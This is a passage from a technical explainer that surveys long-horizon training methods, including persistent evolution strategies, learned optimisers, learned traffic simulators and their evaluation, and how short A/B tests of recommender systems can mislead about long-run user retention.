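The same 2025 work also suggests a way to judge how long a run needs to be. In a model where workers form and leave firms, the effect of the workers' initial effort on average output faded to nothing. The time this took is an estimate of the settling time for average output, though other properties of the population may take longer to settle.

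### Persistent evolution strategies

*Evolution strategies* estimate a gradient without computing derivatives. They add random noise ε to the parameters φ, run the simulation, and measure the loss. If ε has variance σ², the average of ε × loss / σ² is the gradient of a smoothed loss, meaning the loss averaged over nearby parameter values. Smoothing helps on long runs, where the loss can rise and fall steeply over tiny changes in φ.

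To avoid waiting for a whole run before each update, a developer can divide the run into segments, update φ after each one and continue from the state reached. But if each segment draws fresh noise and compares its loss only with that noise, the estimate leaves out the effect of earlier noise on the current state, which brings back short-horizon bias.

*Persistent evolution strategies*, which Paul Vicol, Luke Metz and Jascha Sohl-Dickstein introduced in 2021, correct this by remembering the earlier noise. Each of P *particles* is a pair of runs, one that adds the noise to φ and one that subtracts it. The steps are:

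1. At the start of segment k, draw new noise ε_k for each particle.
2. Add it to the particle's running total, ξ_k = ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_k.
3. Continue both runs for one segment, using φ + ε_k in one and φ − ε_k in the other, and record their losses L_k⁺ and L_k⁻.
4. Estimate the gradient for the segment, update φ, and keep both states and the running total for the next segment.

The estimate is

g_k = [1 / (2σ²P)] × sum over particles of ξ_k · (L_k⁺ − L_k⁻)

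Suppose that raising φ by 1 lowers the loss by 1 in the same segment but raises it by 3 in the next. Over two segments, the true gradient is −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so φ should fall. Using only each segment's own noise gives −1 − 1 = −2, so training would raise φ. With the running total, the estimator multiplies the second segment's change in loss, 3ε_1 − ε_2, by ε_1 + ε_2. The product averages 2σ², which contributes 2 after dividing by σ². The total is then −1 + 2 = 1, which matches the true gradient.

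The estimator is unbiased for the gradient of the smoothed loss over the whole run, and also for the gradient of the original loss if that loss is quadratic. The proof assumes that φ stays fixed throughout the run, but training updates it after every segment, so later estimates include noise that was added to slightly older parameters. The estimate also leaves out consequences that occur after the training horizon ends.

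The drawback is more noise, because the running total of perturbations grows. A run of 2,000 steps in segments of 50 has 40 segments, and by the last one the running total is typically about six times the size of a single perturbation.

### Random and lengthening horizons

A developer still has to choose how long the whole run should be. One common approach draws the horizon N at random from a *log-uniform* distribution,

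p(N) = 1 / [N · ln(N_max/N_min)]

which favours short runs but includes some long ones. With limits of 100 and 2,000 steps, half of the runs are shorter than 447 steps and only 23 per cent reach step 1,000. Another approach, a *curriculum*, starts with short runs and lengthens them gradually, as in the training of learned simulators:

N_j = the smaller of N_max and N_init + Δ × (j/J, rounded down)

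Here j is the number of runs so far, and the horizon grows by Δ after every J runs. A horizon that starts at 100 steps and grows by 100 after every 500 runs would reach 2,000 steps after 9,500 runs.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, point out that both approaches start every run from a newly initialised network. The optimiser therefore repeats the early steps in every run, including those it has mastered, and gets little practice on the later steps, where it is more likely to fail.

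Their method, ELO, adds a *resume buffer*, a form of persistent-state training. After each run, it saves the state with the lowest loss, which is usually just before progress stops or the loss begins to climb. The next run starts from the saved state with probability 0.8, and from a new network otherwise. Each run lasts at most 2,000 steps, but training can continue much further across a chain of runs. When Huang and colleagues increased the probability of resuming from 0.1 to 0.9, the latest step reached rose from 5,153 to 91,221.

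The buffer also saves the running totals of the noise, and Huang and colleagues argue that the gradient estimates therefore remain unbiased. Their short proof doesn't cover how the method chooses the state. The loss depends partly on the noise, so picking the state with the lowest loss favours some noise values over others, which could introduce bias.

Frequent resuming on its own made training unstable, because the optimiser was trained on difficult late states before it could handle easy ones. ELO therefore starts by imitating a reliable hand-designed optimiser. At first, the hand-designed optimiser makes all the updates, and the learned one is trained to match their direction and size. The learned optimiser's updates then gradually replace those of the hand-designed one, and its objective shifts from imitation to reducing the loss of the network it is training. In a test on language-model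 training, imitation alone helped considerably, and adding the buffer helped further, by a margin that grew at later steps.

### What the longer chains achieved

Huang and colleagues trained their optimisers on four tiny image-classification tasks, using networks with one hidden layer of 32 units, in less than seven hours on a single graphics processor. They then used the optimisers to train much larger image classifiers for 50,000 steps. One of the two designs, small_fc, applies the same network of about 2,400 parameters to every weight separately, much as an automaton applies one network to every cell. The other, Celo2, also processes whole matrices of weights. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that two types of network, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, classified correctly after training with each of these optimisers or with AdamW, a standard hand-designed optimiser.

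| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| small_fc, random horizons | 65.3 | 32.1 |
| small_fc, lengthening horizons and imitation | 71.9 | 67.7 |
| small_fc, ELO | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Celo2, random horizons | 75.8 | 75.9 |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| AdamW | 75.8 | 74.0 |

ELO made a large difference to small_fc but added only about half a point to Celo2, which already worked well. The table doesn't isolate the effect of a longer horizon, because the curriculum version also imitated a hand-designed optimiser. That version worked better with a maximum horizon of 10,000 steps than with 30,000.

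On two small language models, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon, a newer hand-designed optimiser. On a larger model with 1.3 billion parameters, Muon did best. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimisers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones.

The mismatch between short and long runs came up again when they chose how often to resume. On a 10,000-step image task, resuming with probability 0.1 gave the lowest loss. On a language model trained for about 19,000 steps, more frequent resuming did better, so they chose 0.8. The two tests differ in more than length, so length may not be the only reason for the different results. The same language model appears in the final results, which makes ELO's advantage there slightly less convincing.

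### A learned value function after the cut

In the exact fishery, a terminal value on the remaining stock corrected a one-period run. When nobody knows the right price, training can estimate it. A *value function* V(s) predicts the total future reward from state s under the current rule, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Training adjusts it until the value of each state roughly matches the next reward plus the discounted value of the following state. A run of n steps then gets the score

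r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(n−1)·r_{n−1} + γ^n·V(s_n)

With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward of 1 per step, the total discounted reward is 100. In a five-step run, the simulated rewards contribute 4.9 and the value function V contributes 95.1. Training on short runs can therefore account for very distant consequences, but only if V is accurate. If V leaves out the effect of overfishing, for example, the rule will overfish.

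As in the fishery, the estimate can be rougher when the run is longer, because its weight γ^n is smaller. With an exact simulator, this is a reason to make the run as long as computation and gradient noise allow.

### Staying short when the simulator is learned

Long runs are harder to justify in a learned simulator, because its errors accumulate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Dreamer-SAC*, measured this trade-off in simulated driving. A network encodes readings from the car's camera and laser range sensor as a compact state, and a learned model predicts how that state and the rewards will change. The car is rewarded for progress and speed, and penalised for drifting from the centre of the lane, leaving the road and crashing.

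Training samples stored driving data and starts an imagined run of H steps from every sampled state. The real and imagined steps together train the value function and the driving policy. Real steps use the one-step form of the score above, while imagined runs use the multi-step form. The method then discards the imagined runs so that later training doesn't rely on an outdated model's predictions.

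The total reward for a drive peaked at 371.4 with five imagined steps and fell to 285.6 with 20, a drop of 23 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the peak to a balance between more training data and more accumulated model error. But going from 5 to 20 imagined steps for every real one also raises the share of imagined data from 83 to 95 per cent. Some of the drop may therefore come from the smaller share of real data, rather than from errors late in each run.

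A single horizon also has to serve two purposes. Imagined runs take the policy to the states it would reach in use, which favours longer runs. They also provide the gradient for improving the policy, and this gradient gets noisier with each step it passes through. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a different run length for each purpose. It first runs the current policy in the learned model for many steps, without computing gradients, to reach states typical of that policy. It then starts short runs from those states, ends each with a learned value function, and computes gradients through the short runs only.

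Without the value function, this method would have the same weakness as the sample pool for cellular automata, where no run is penalised for the damage it leaves to the next. The value function penalises that damage at the end of the run that causes it. Model error remains a problem in both parts of the method. In the long part, it can make the policy practise in unrealistic states, and in the short part, it gives the policy the wrong score for what it does there.

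## Traffic simulators trained on recordings of a few seconds

Before a self-driving car goes on the road, its developers test it in simulated traffic. Learned models often control the surrounding vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians (all "vehicles" below), because hand-written rules miss much of how people drive. But the recordings these models learn from are short. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset provides about 480,000 for training, each 9.1 seconds long, while a real trip takes many minutes.

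A common approach is to cut the recorded movements into half-second pieces and train a network to predict each vehicle's next piece from the recorded situation. SMART, a model from 2024, works this way. The standard test gives a model the first 1.1 seconds of a recording and has it simulate the next 8 seconds. It then compares the simulated speeds, distances, collisions and departures from the road with the recorded ones. Because the test matches each simulated vehicle to a recorded one, it scores a fixed set of vehicles.

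### How a scene empties

In longer runs, the car under test drives away from some of those vehicles and into streets where the simulator has placed nobody. Suppose 30 vehicles are within range at the start, 5 per cent of those present leave each second, and a new ones arrive. The number in range then follows

n_{t+1} = 0.95·n_t + a

With a = 1.5, arrivals balance departures and the number of vehicles stays at 30. A model that can only move existing vehicles has a = 0, which leaves about 20 vehicles after 8 seconds, 6 after 30 seconds and 1 after a minute. Training such a model on longer recordings would not help, because it still could not add vehicles.

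A model that does add vehicles must get the rate right. In this example the number of vehicles settles at a/0.05, whatever the starting number, with a settling time of 20 seconds. If the model learns a = 1.2 instead of 1.5, the scene eventually has 20 per cent too few vehicles. After 8 seconds the shortfall is only 7 per cent, so a short test could easily miss it.

### Alternating between moving and adding vehicles

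InfGen, the model that Yang, Tan and Krähenbühl (2025) introduce in *Long-term Traffic Simulation with Interleaved Autoregressive Motion and Scenario Generation*, learns entries and exits along with movement. It represents traffic as a sequence of tokens, as a language model represents text, and repeats three steps every half second:

1. For each vehicle, it selects one of 2,048 typical half-second movements and a token that keeps or removes the vehicle.
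2. It then outputs either an "add" token or a "begin motion" token. After "add", it selects one of 1,849 positions on a 3-metre grid and one of 120 headings for the new vehicle, then repeats this step.
3. "Begin motion" ends the additions and starts the next half second.

If a scene has two vehicles and one leaves as another arrives, the sequence is: movement, movement, keep, remove, add, position, heading, begin motion.

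Each recording is split into 18 half-second steps, and the network learns to predict each token from the recorded tokens before it. Short recordings can be enough because they include vehicles entering and leaving. Yang and colleagues claim stable runs up to six times as long as those in training, but their reported tests last 30 seconds, about 3.3 times the length of a recording. In many of these tests, the car was already reaching the edge of the available map.

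InfGen was compared with SMART and with CAT-K, a similar model with extra closed-loop training. Neither SMART nor CAT-K can create vehicles, so a distance rule determined which of the original vehicles counted as entering or leaving.

| Model | Average error in number of vehicles | Growth rate of that error | Realism over 30 s | Realism of movement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 12.0 | 0.31 | 0.652 | 0.743 |
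| CAT-K | 12.2 | 0.32 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| InfGen | 8.1 | 0.15 | 0.661 | 0.743 |

InfGen's clearest advantage is in the number of vehicles, where its error grew about half as fast. Its lead in overall realism is tiny. For the last column, Yang and colleagues switched off entries and exits in all three models, and the scores were nearly the same. Running the old test for longer therefore reveals the problem only if the test also measures the population.

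No recording goes past the ninth second, so the error in the number of vehicles is measured against the recordings as a whole. A quiet road that correctly stays quiet would therefore count as an error.

Learning when to remove vehicles also improved realism. When Yang and colleagues replaced learned removal with a distance rule, overall realism fell from 0.667 to 0.633 on a sample of the test scenes, mainly because movement and interactions became less realistic. InfGen makes visible mistakes, such as placing vehicles on the edge of the road or leaving new ones standing in a traffic lane. It also uses only the last six seconds of each vehicle's movements, which may be too short for busy junctions, where traffic from different directions takes turns over longer periods.

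### Why emptier roads can score better

RosettaSim, described by Xiao, Feng and Yan (2026) in *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling*, also moves the existing vehicles and then adds new ones, specifying the type, position and heading of each. It uses a fixed rule to remove vehicles when they leave the map. The network includes a small language model because movements, like words, include a few that are very common and many more that are rare. The benefit seems small, since adding a language model with frozen weights raised the score on a sample of the 8-second test only from 0.7631 to 0.7638.

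Xiao and colleagues score traffic flow and behaviour separately in 30-second runs. The flow score compares the numbers of vehicles entering and leaving with those in real recordings. The behaviour score covers speeds, distances, collisions and staying on the road. The table also shows the collision component of the behaviour score. Higher is better for every score.

| Model | Traffic flow | Behaviour | Collisions |
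|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7175 | 0.7602 | 0.963 |
| CAT-K | 0.7191 | 0.7581 | 0.960 |
| InfGen | 0.7637 | 0.6973 | 0.846 |
| RosettaSim | 0.7846 | 0.7414 | 0.879 |

RosettaSim has the most realistic flow, but the two models that never add vehicles have the best behaviour scores. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to emptier roads, where vehicles have fewer chances to collide. In the example above, without arrivals, the number of vehicles around each one falls from 29 to about 5 in 30 seconds, so collisions would become rarer even if the driving did not improve.

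The 8-second test supports this explanation. Without adding vehicles, RosettaSim scored 0.8105 for interactions between vehicles, about the same as SMART's 0.8089. Over 30 seconds, when it did add vehicles, it scored 0.766 and SMART scored 0.828. However, some of the extra collisions may result from how RosettaSim adds vehicles, since it does not predict their starting speed and sometimes places them across the edge of the road. Running every model for 30 seconds with the same number of vehicles would separate the two causes, but Xiao and colleagues do not report such a test. They also found that the behaviour scores of SMART and CAT-K fell during the run, so emptier roads cannot be improving every part of the score.

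The combined score is the harmonic mean of the behaviour and flow scores, which stays low if either is low. This is meant to stop a model from making up for unrealistic flow with good behaviour. RosettaSim comes first with 0.7624. SMART scores 0.7383 and beats InfGen, at 0.7290, even though the road empties in SMART's simulations. The behaviour score already favours empty roads, and combining it with the flow score cannot correct that. RosettaSim's lead over InfGen on behaviour is also uncertain, because a separate check of the scoring method put InfGen ahead, 0.702 to 0.690.

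### Scores that reward the most common event

A measure can also score unrealistic entries above realistic ones. Yang and colleagues used one based on how far from the car new vehicles appear. It divides the distance into ten bands, gives each simulated entry the share of real entries in its band, and takes the geometric mean of these shares. About 34 per cent of real entries fall in the outermost band. A model whose entries all fall there scores 0.337, which is higher than the 0.157 for a model that reproduces the real pattern exactly.

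SMART and CAT-K both scored 0.3371 in the InfGen tests because the distance rule counts vehicles as entering only when they cross the outer boundary. InfGen's lower score of 0.3169 is therefore not evidence that it places vehicles less realistically. Scoring the number of entries has the same problem, and Xiao and colleagues found that scenes with no entries received the highest scores. Squared error favoured a flat population in chaotic systems for a similar reason, since both measures give better scores to a safe guess than to realistic variation. Xiao and colleagues switched to the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the numbers of entries and exits. It compares whole distributions and is zero only when they match.

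Xiao and colleagues' behaviour score compares each simulated segment with the most similar real scenes, so that fast traffic is not judged against mostly slow recordings. In 8-second runs, this method correlated better with the standard test (0.83) than comparing every segment with the whole dataset (0.74). In 30-second runs, it failed for entries and exits. As the simulated road emptied, the method compared it with emptier real scenes, and the scores of SMART and CAT-K rose. Xiao and colleagues therefore compare entries and exits with the whole dataset. Agreement with an established 8-second test is weak evidence that a measure is reliable in longer runs, because the number of vehicles has hardly begun to drift after 8 seconds.

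### Recorded states or closed-loop training

InfGen and RosettaSim train on recorded states, so neither gets practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models*, Bitzer, Cimurs and colleagues (2024) measured how much such practice helps. They trained the same basic network in different ways on drone recordings of German motorway entries and exits, cut into 10-second pieces of 20 steps. In closed-loop training, the network drives for the whole piece, and the gradient passes back through every step. The table shows results from tests in which the network controlled all the vehicles, about 26 per scene.

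| Training | Vehicles that collided | Time off the road | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, from recorded states | 3.10% | 4.36% | 4.15 m |
| Closed loop, one vehicle, others replayed | 0.63% | 1.46% | 1.69 m |
| Closed loop, all vehicles | 0.51% | 0.68% | 1.25 m |
| Closed loop, all vehicles, adversarial loss added | 0.39% | 0.59% | 0.93 m |
| Closed loop, all vehicles, adversarial loss and collision penalty added | 0.17% | 2.28% | 1.47 m |

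Closed-loop training cut collisions to about a sixth. Part of the gain may come from extra training, because the closed-loop networks started with the weights of networks already trained on recorded states. The second row doesn't include population response, because replayed vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the trained vehicle does. Training all the vehicles together halved the time spent off the road.

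The adversarial loss comes from a second network that learns to tell simulated traffic from real traffic, while the driving network learns to make them harder to tell apart. This loss worked well when combined with the position error, but one version trained without the position error was very unstable. Its position error averaged 7.8 metres, with a similar spread between training runs. The collision penalty reduced collisions further but almost quadrupled the time spent off the road. Bitzer and colleagues warn that such penalties can make other aspects of driving less realistic.

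These tests lasted only 10 seconds, and newer results for CAT-K suggest that the benefit does not always last in longer runs. In the 8-second test, CAT-K scored 0.7846 and SMART 0.7814. Over 30 seconds, CAT-K was slightly behind SMART in the movement-only comparison by Yang and colleagues and in the behaviour score of Xiao and colleagues. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. CAT-K's error in the number of vehicles was also no better than SMART's, since practice in driving does not add the missing vehicles that should arrive during the run.

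### Forty thousand steps at an intersection

Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) present Enactor, which has run for much longer, in *A Generative Model for Closed-Loop Microsimulation of Signalized Intersections*. They trained it on six hours of simulated traffic at a virtual copy of an intersection in Florida. The traffic came from SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written driving rules. Enactor predicts each vehicle's speed and heading a tenth of a second ahead. Training uses windows of 20 steps and gradually replaces SUMO's states with the network's own predictions.

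The test lasted 40,000 steps, or 4,000 seconds. SUMO supplied the arrivals, the traffic lights and each vehicle's first few steps, after which Enactor controlled the vehicle. Ranjan and colleagues compared Enactor with IntTrajSim, their earlier model, with and without an added rule for stopping at the line. A near-collision here means two vehicles are less than a second from colliding.

| Model | Red lights run | Near-collisions | Average travel time | Average speed |
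|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | 0 | 32 | 28.2 s | 2.82 m/s |
| IntTrajSim | 175 | 258 | 16.3 s | 4.81 m/s |
| IntTrajSim with stopping rule | 169 | 378 | 23.9 s | 3.28 m/s |
| Enactor without leader's position | 199 | 577 | 27.2 s | 2.87 m/s |
| Enactor | 5 | 366 | 28.8 s | 2.68 m/s |

The fourth row shows a version that does not receive the position of the rear bumper of the vehicle ahead. It slows down for red lights and other vehicles but often stops too late. Its average speed and travel time are close to SUMO's, yet it ran 199 red lights, so a model can have realistic averages and still drive dangerously. Even the full model had 11 times as many near-collisions as SUMO.

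IntTrajSim without the stopping rule had fewer near-collisions than Enactor, possibly because its intersection had fewer vehicles in it at a time. The average number present equals the arrival rate times the average travel time. With 1,026 arrivals in 4,000 seconds, that gives about seven vehicles for Enactor and four for IntTrajSim, whose vehicles crossed much faster.

On a second layout with fewer lanes, IntTrajSim's average position error over two seconds was slightly lower than Enactor's, at 0.122 metres against 0.128. In the long simulation, however, IntTrajSim's vehicles ran 278 red lights and Enactor's ran one. Enactor still had 534 near-collisions, compared with 42 for SUMO, and its vehicles were slow to move off when the lights turned green.

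The test is easier than its 40,000 steps suggest, because each vehicle stays for only about 28 seconds, or 280 steps, before SUMO supplies a new one in a realistic state. A vehicle's errors can persist after it leaves only through their effects on other vehicles, for example in a queue. Enactor also doesn't have to learn when vehicles arrive, which was the main difficulty for InfGen.

Because SUMO is the ground truth, a perfect score would mean only that Enactor had copied SUMO's hand-written rules, which make drivers unrealistically orderly. Ranjan and colleagues describe the test as a controlled trial of long-run stability and do not propose Enactor as a replacement for SUMO.

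They also trained Enactor on 54 minutes of real video from an intersection and tested it on the next 6 minutes. When predicting ten seconds ahead, the better of two versions was off by 2.04 metres on average, compared with 3.61 metres for the best constant-speed method. The test scored each vehicle's predictions separately instead of running the whole intersection in a closed loop, because a recording cannot show how real drivers would have responded to simulated ones. The distributions of speeds and queue lengths over an hour can still be measured from a recording, so one could compare a closed-loop run with them, as researchers do for chaotic systems. That would require cleaner data, since over a third of the vehicle tracks in this video were incomplete.

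## Recommender systems and user retention

A *recommender system* chooses which videos, posts or products a website shows to each user. Developers usually judge a change to it with an *A/B test*, which gives a random group of users the new version, keeps another group on the old one and compares the two. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 specialists from online platforms and universities. Typical tests last between three days and three months, although the platforms care about results over quarters and years. One such result is *retention*, the share of users who keep coming back.

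### A variant that wins the test and loses users

Suppose 1,000 people join a service each month and 10 per cent of its users leave. The number of users settles at 10,000, where arrivals balance departures, as with the vehicles in a traffic simulator. A new variant of the recommender raises use per person by 5 per cent but also raises monthly departures to 12 per cent. If everyone gets the variant, the number of users after t months is

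n_t = 8,333 + 1,667 × 0.88^t

| Months since the change | Users | Total use compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | +5.0% |
| 1 | 9,800 | +2.9% |
| 2 | 9,624 | +1.1% |
| 3 | 9,469 | −0.6% |
| 6 | 9,107 | −4.4% |
| 12 | 8,693 | −8.7% |
| Settled | 8,333 | −12.5% |

If the developer adds up the monthly totals from month 0, the variant stays ahead for six months and falls behind in the seventh.

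A longer test doesn't help if it measures only the people who remain. Average use per active user stays 5 per cent higher under the new version indefinitely, because people who leave drop out of the average. The departure rate is more useful because it determines the average stay, which is 10 months under the old version and 8.3 under the new one. Total use in the long run is arrivals × average stay × monthly use per active user, so the new version is worth launching only if fewer than 10.5 per cent of users leave each month.

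One month of data could be enough to detect a rise in departures, given enough users. With the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent chance of detection, a test needs about 3,800 users in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 12 per cent, and about 58,000 in each group to detect a rise from 10 to 10.5 per cent. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) cites a report from Netflix that its retention is already so high that linking changes in retention to the recommender is difficult and takes large samples.

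### When users differ

Even an exact measurement of departures can mislead if some users are much more loyal than others. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, analyses a model with four types of user. Each has a trait x that the recommender can see and a trait e that it can't, and each trait is either 1/4 or 3/4. The recommender gives users with trait x recommendations of quality q(x), between 0 and 1. At the end of each period, a user leaves with probability

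P(leave) = (1 − q(x)) · (1 − e)

If F(x, e) is the number of new users of one type per period, the population of that type settles at

m(x, e) = F(x, e) / P(leave)

In Ma's example, the four user types are equally common among arrivals. Under the old version, quality is q(x) = x, which gives 0.25 for the low segment (x = 1/4) and 0.75 for the high segment (x = 3/4). The new version raises quality for the low segment to 0.44 and lowers it for the high segment to 0.70. In the table, "loyal" users are those with e = 3/4, and the others are "restless".

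| Type | Share of arrivals | Share of users, old version | Average stay, old | Average stay, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High segment, loyal | 25% | 56% | 16.0 periods | 13.5 periods |
| High segment, restless | 25% | 19% | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Low segment, loyal | 25% | 19% | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Low segment, restless | 25% | 6% | 1.8 | 2.4 |

In a one-period test, the new version raises average quality from 0.625 to 0.637 and cuts departures from 14.1 to 13.6 per cent. Once the population settles, however, average quality is only 0.611, departures are 14.6 per cent and there are 3.5 per cent fewer users than before the change. The population grows for two periods and doesn't drop below its old level until the seventh.

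The test is misleading because it counts every departure equally. A loyal high-segment user who leaves would have stayed another 13 periods or more, while a restless low-segment user whom the new version keeps will stay only two or three. A developer could correct this with a terminal value, as in the fishery, that weights each remaining user by how long they are likely to stay. Loyalty is hidden in this model, so the developer would have to estimate it, perhaps from how long each user has already stayed.

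Ma also derives general conditions. Let α be the share of arrivals with both traits high, which is also the share with both low, and let q_H and q_L be the new quality for the high and low segments. The test shows higher average quality if

(12α + 3)·q_H + (3 − 4α)·q_L > 8α + 3

and fewer departures if

6·q_H + 2·q_L > 5

The population nevertheless shrinks in the long run if

(4α + 1)/(1 − q_H) + (3 − 4α)/(1 − q_L) < 8(4α + 3)/3

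When all three conditions hold, the test favours the worse version on both measures. This requires the percentage gain in quality for the low segment to be more than nine times the percentage loss for the high segment. In the example, it is twelve times.

The model therefore shows that such an error is possible, but not how common it is. It is not supported by field data, and it assumes that new users arrive at the same rate however good the service is. Ma adds that a platform that changes constantly may never reach a steady state.

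### Whom the data leave out

In Ma's example, the high segment makes up half of arrivals but three quarters of users, because the old recommender suited these people and kept them. A developer who trains a new recommender on the platform's records is therefore using data mostly from people who liked the old one. This is a form of state-distribution shift, since the new recommender will attract and keep a different mix of users. Ma identifies the problem but leaves measuring and fixing it to future research.

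People who have already left are missing from a test, though their reactions might reveal most about what drives users away. Short tests also miss many occasional users. Someone who visits on one day in 30, at random, has about a 21 per cent chance of appearing in a seven-day test, while a daily visitor is certain to appear. Sigerson and colleagues call this activity bias and list it among the unsolved problems. Testing on new users from their first day would prevent the old version from affecting who is present, but collecting enough people would take longer.

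### How often short tests get it wrong

The workshop participants largely agreed that the short-term and long-term effects of a change rarely go in opposite directions. Microsoft looked for a statistically significant result that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. At Pinterest, an image-sharing site, adding notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent after more than a year, a smaller effect in the same direction.

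The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) predicted each measure's effect at day 63 from its own values over the first 14 days, for 1,098 test groups. About 95 per cent of the conclusions matched those from the real day-63 results. High agreement is easy to reach when most changes make no clear difference. If only 5 per cent of them deserved a launch, for example, a rule that never launched anything would be right 95 per cent of the time. Identifying the changes that merited a launch on the day-63 results is a harder test, and the early data identified 79 per cent of them in one analysis and 65 per cent in another.

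Most of the known exceptions involve the quality of content:

- Facebook switched off some of its quality filters for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4 per cent more content than others. After two years, they were less active.
- Facebook also tried sending only the most relevant notifications. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.
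- YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks and up after three months.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) gives an older example from YouTube, which in 2012 began to rank videos by watch time as well as expected clicks. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term.

Reversals may be more common than these records suggest. Platforms usually stop a test early if its effects are very large, so few long records of such changes exist. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. According to the workshop, reversals are also more likely in pricing tests and in games that charge players so aggressively that they leave.

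### Early signals that stand in for retention

A *surrogate measure* is an early signal, or a combination of several, that predicts a later outcome. It correctly estimates the effect of a change on that outcome if the change affects the outcome only through those signals, and if the signals predict the outcome as well after the change as before.

The simplest way to build a surrogate is to compare users and see which early behaviour correlates with staying. This also assumes that nothing else causes both. People with more free time use a service more and also stay longer. In the churn example, a surrogate built this way could predict better retention from the 5 per cent rise in use, even though more people leave. The music service Pandora varied the number of adverts in a 21-month test, which let researchers check such methods against the true effects. The estimates were often biased and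 sometimes had the wrong sign.

A surrogate that used to work can also become unreliable under a new policy. Suppose that, in past tests, each extra percentage point of retention at day 7 came with half a point at day 60. A developer then starts sending each user a notification on day 7, which raises day-7 retention by 4 points. The surrogate predicts a gain of 2 points at day 60, but that gain may not appear if the notification did not make the service more useful. Permanent changes are also hard to evaluate with a surrogate, because they continue to affect users after the early signals have been recorded.

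The workshop participants preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments, but few platforms have run enough long ones. Chance differences between groups can also create a false correlation between early and late results. If the group given the new version happens to contain keener users, both results will be too high even when the change has no effect. One solution is to split each test's users at random into two halves, then measure the early effect in one and the late effect in the other.

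Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest chose its signals. They took people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked for behaviour on a single day that preceded two weeks with at least three active days in each. About 4 per cent made this change. Saving images and exploring related ones were associated with a higher chance of the change, both before and after adjusting for how many images people saw and for their usual habits. More clicks were associated with a higher chance before the adjustment but a lower chance after it.

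Opening an image and leaving it within a second was also a useful negative signal. In a live test, a recommender that penalised this improved the overall figures, but longer measurement showed retention falling among users outside Pinterest's core group. The one-second limit applied to everyone, and these users often saved or clicked after shorter looks. With a half-second limit for them, the numbers of daily and weekly users showed a positive trend in both groups during a month-long test.

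### Rewarding return visits

A developer can train on the return visits themselves instead of looking for a substitute. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) used a reward that combined clicks, the number of items viewed and the inverse of the time until the next visit. They evaluated it on synthetic data and shopping records, without a live test.

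Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, applied the idea to the Chinese video app Kuaishou. If T_i is the gap between visit i and the next one, their method minimises

T_1 + γ·T_2 + γ²·T_3 + …

with γ = 0.95. The discount applies once per visit and not at every request for new videos, since 50 requests would otherwise reduce the weight of the next gap to about 8 per cent. The policy controls eight weights, which determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and other responses count in ranking the videos.

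Return times are noisy and depend on weekends, news and personal habits. Cai and colleagues therefore divide each return time by a predicted one and cap the ratio at 3. The cap limits the noise, but a very long absence then counts no more than a moderately long one. They train separate policies for very active and less active users so that the very active users don't dominate. Because a return time is only known hours or days later, they also give the policy an immediate reward for watch time and interactions, which brings back part of the short-term objective.

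In a simulator built from Kuaishou's records, the method raised next-day retention to 61.8 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent for a standard search over ranking weights. Counting later gaps between visits as well as the next one contributed only half a percentage point of that gain. In a live test against the same kind of search, the method raised next-day retention by just 0.053 per cent. The live result is much stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a model of how people decide to return.

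### Modelling how habits respond

Another approach builds the objective on an explicit model of habits. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) ask when a recommender should suggest that a user take a break. They model how often a person visits, λ, and the person's interest, z, which lies between 0 and 1. On a share p of visits, the system suggests a break instead of showing content:

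dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here α is the rate at which the habit fades, β is how strongly content draws people back, γ is how fast interest recovers and δ is how fast content uses up interest. Ecologists use the same equations for predators and prey, with visits here as the predators and interest as the prey. Visits decline only some time after interest has run low, so a short test of a more intensive recommender can end while visits are still high.

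If visits don't die out, they settle at

λ* = (γ/δ) · [1/(1 − p)] · [1 − (α/β)/(1 − p)]

The best share of visits on which to suggest a break is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative. When breaks help, this share keeps interest at one half, the level at which it recovers fastest. With α/β = 0.4 and γ/δ = 1, the system should suggest a break on 20 per cent of visits, which raises the visit rate from 0.600 to 0.625. However, some of those visits lead to a suggested break instead of content, so the rate at which the person sees content, λ*(1 − p), falls from 0.6 to 0.5. A platform that earns money from viewing would therefore earn less by following this rule.

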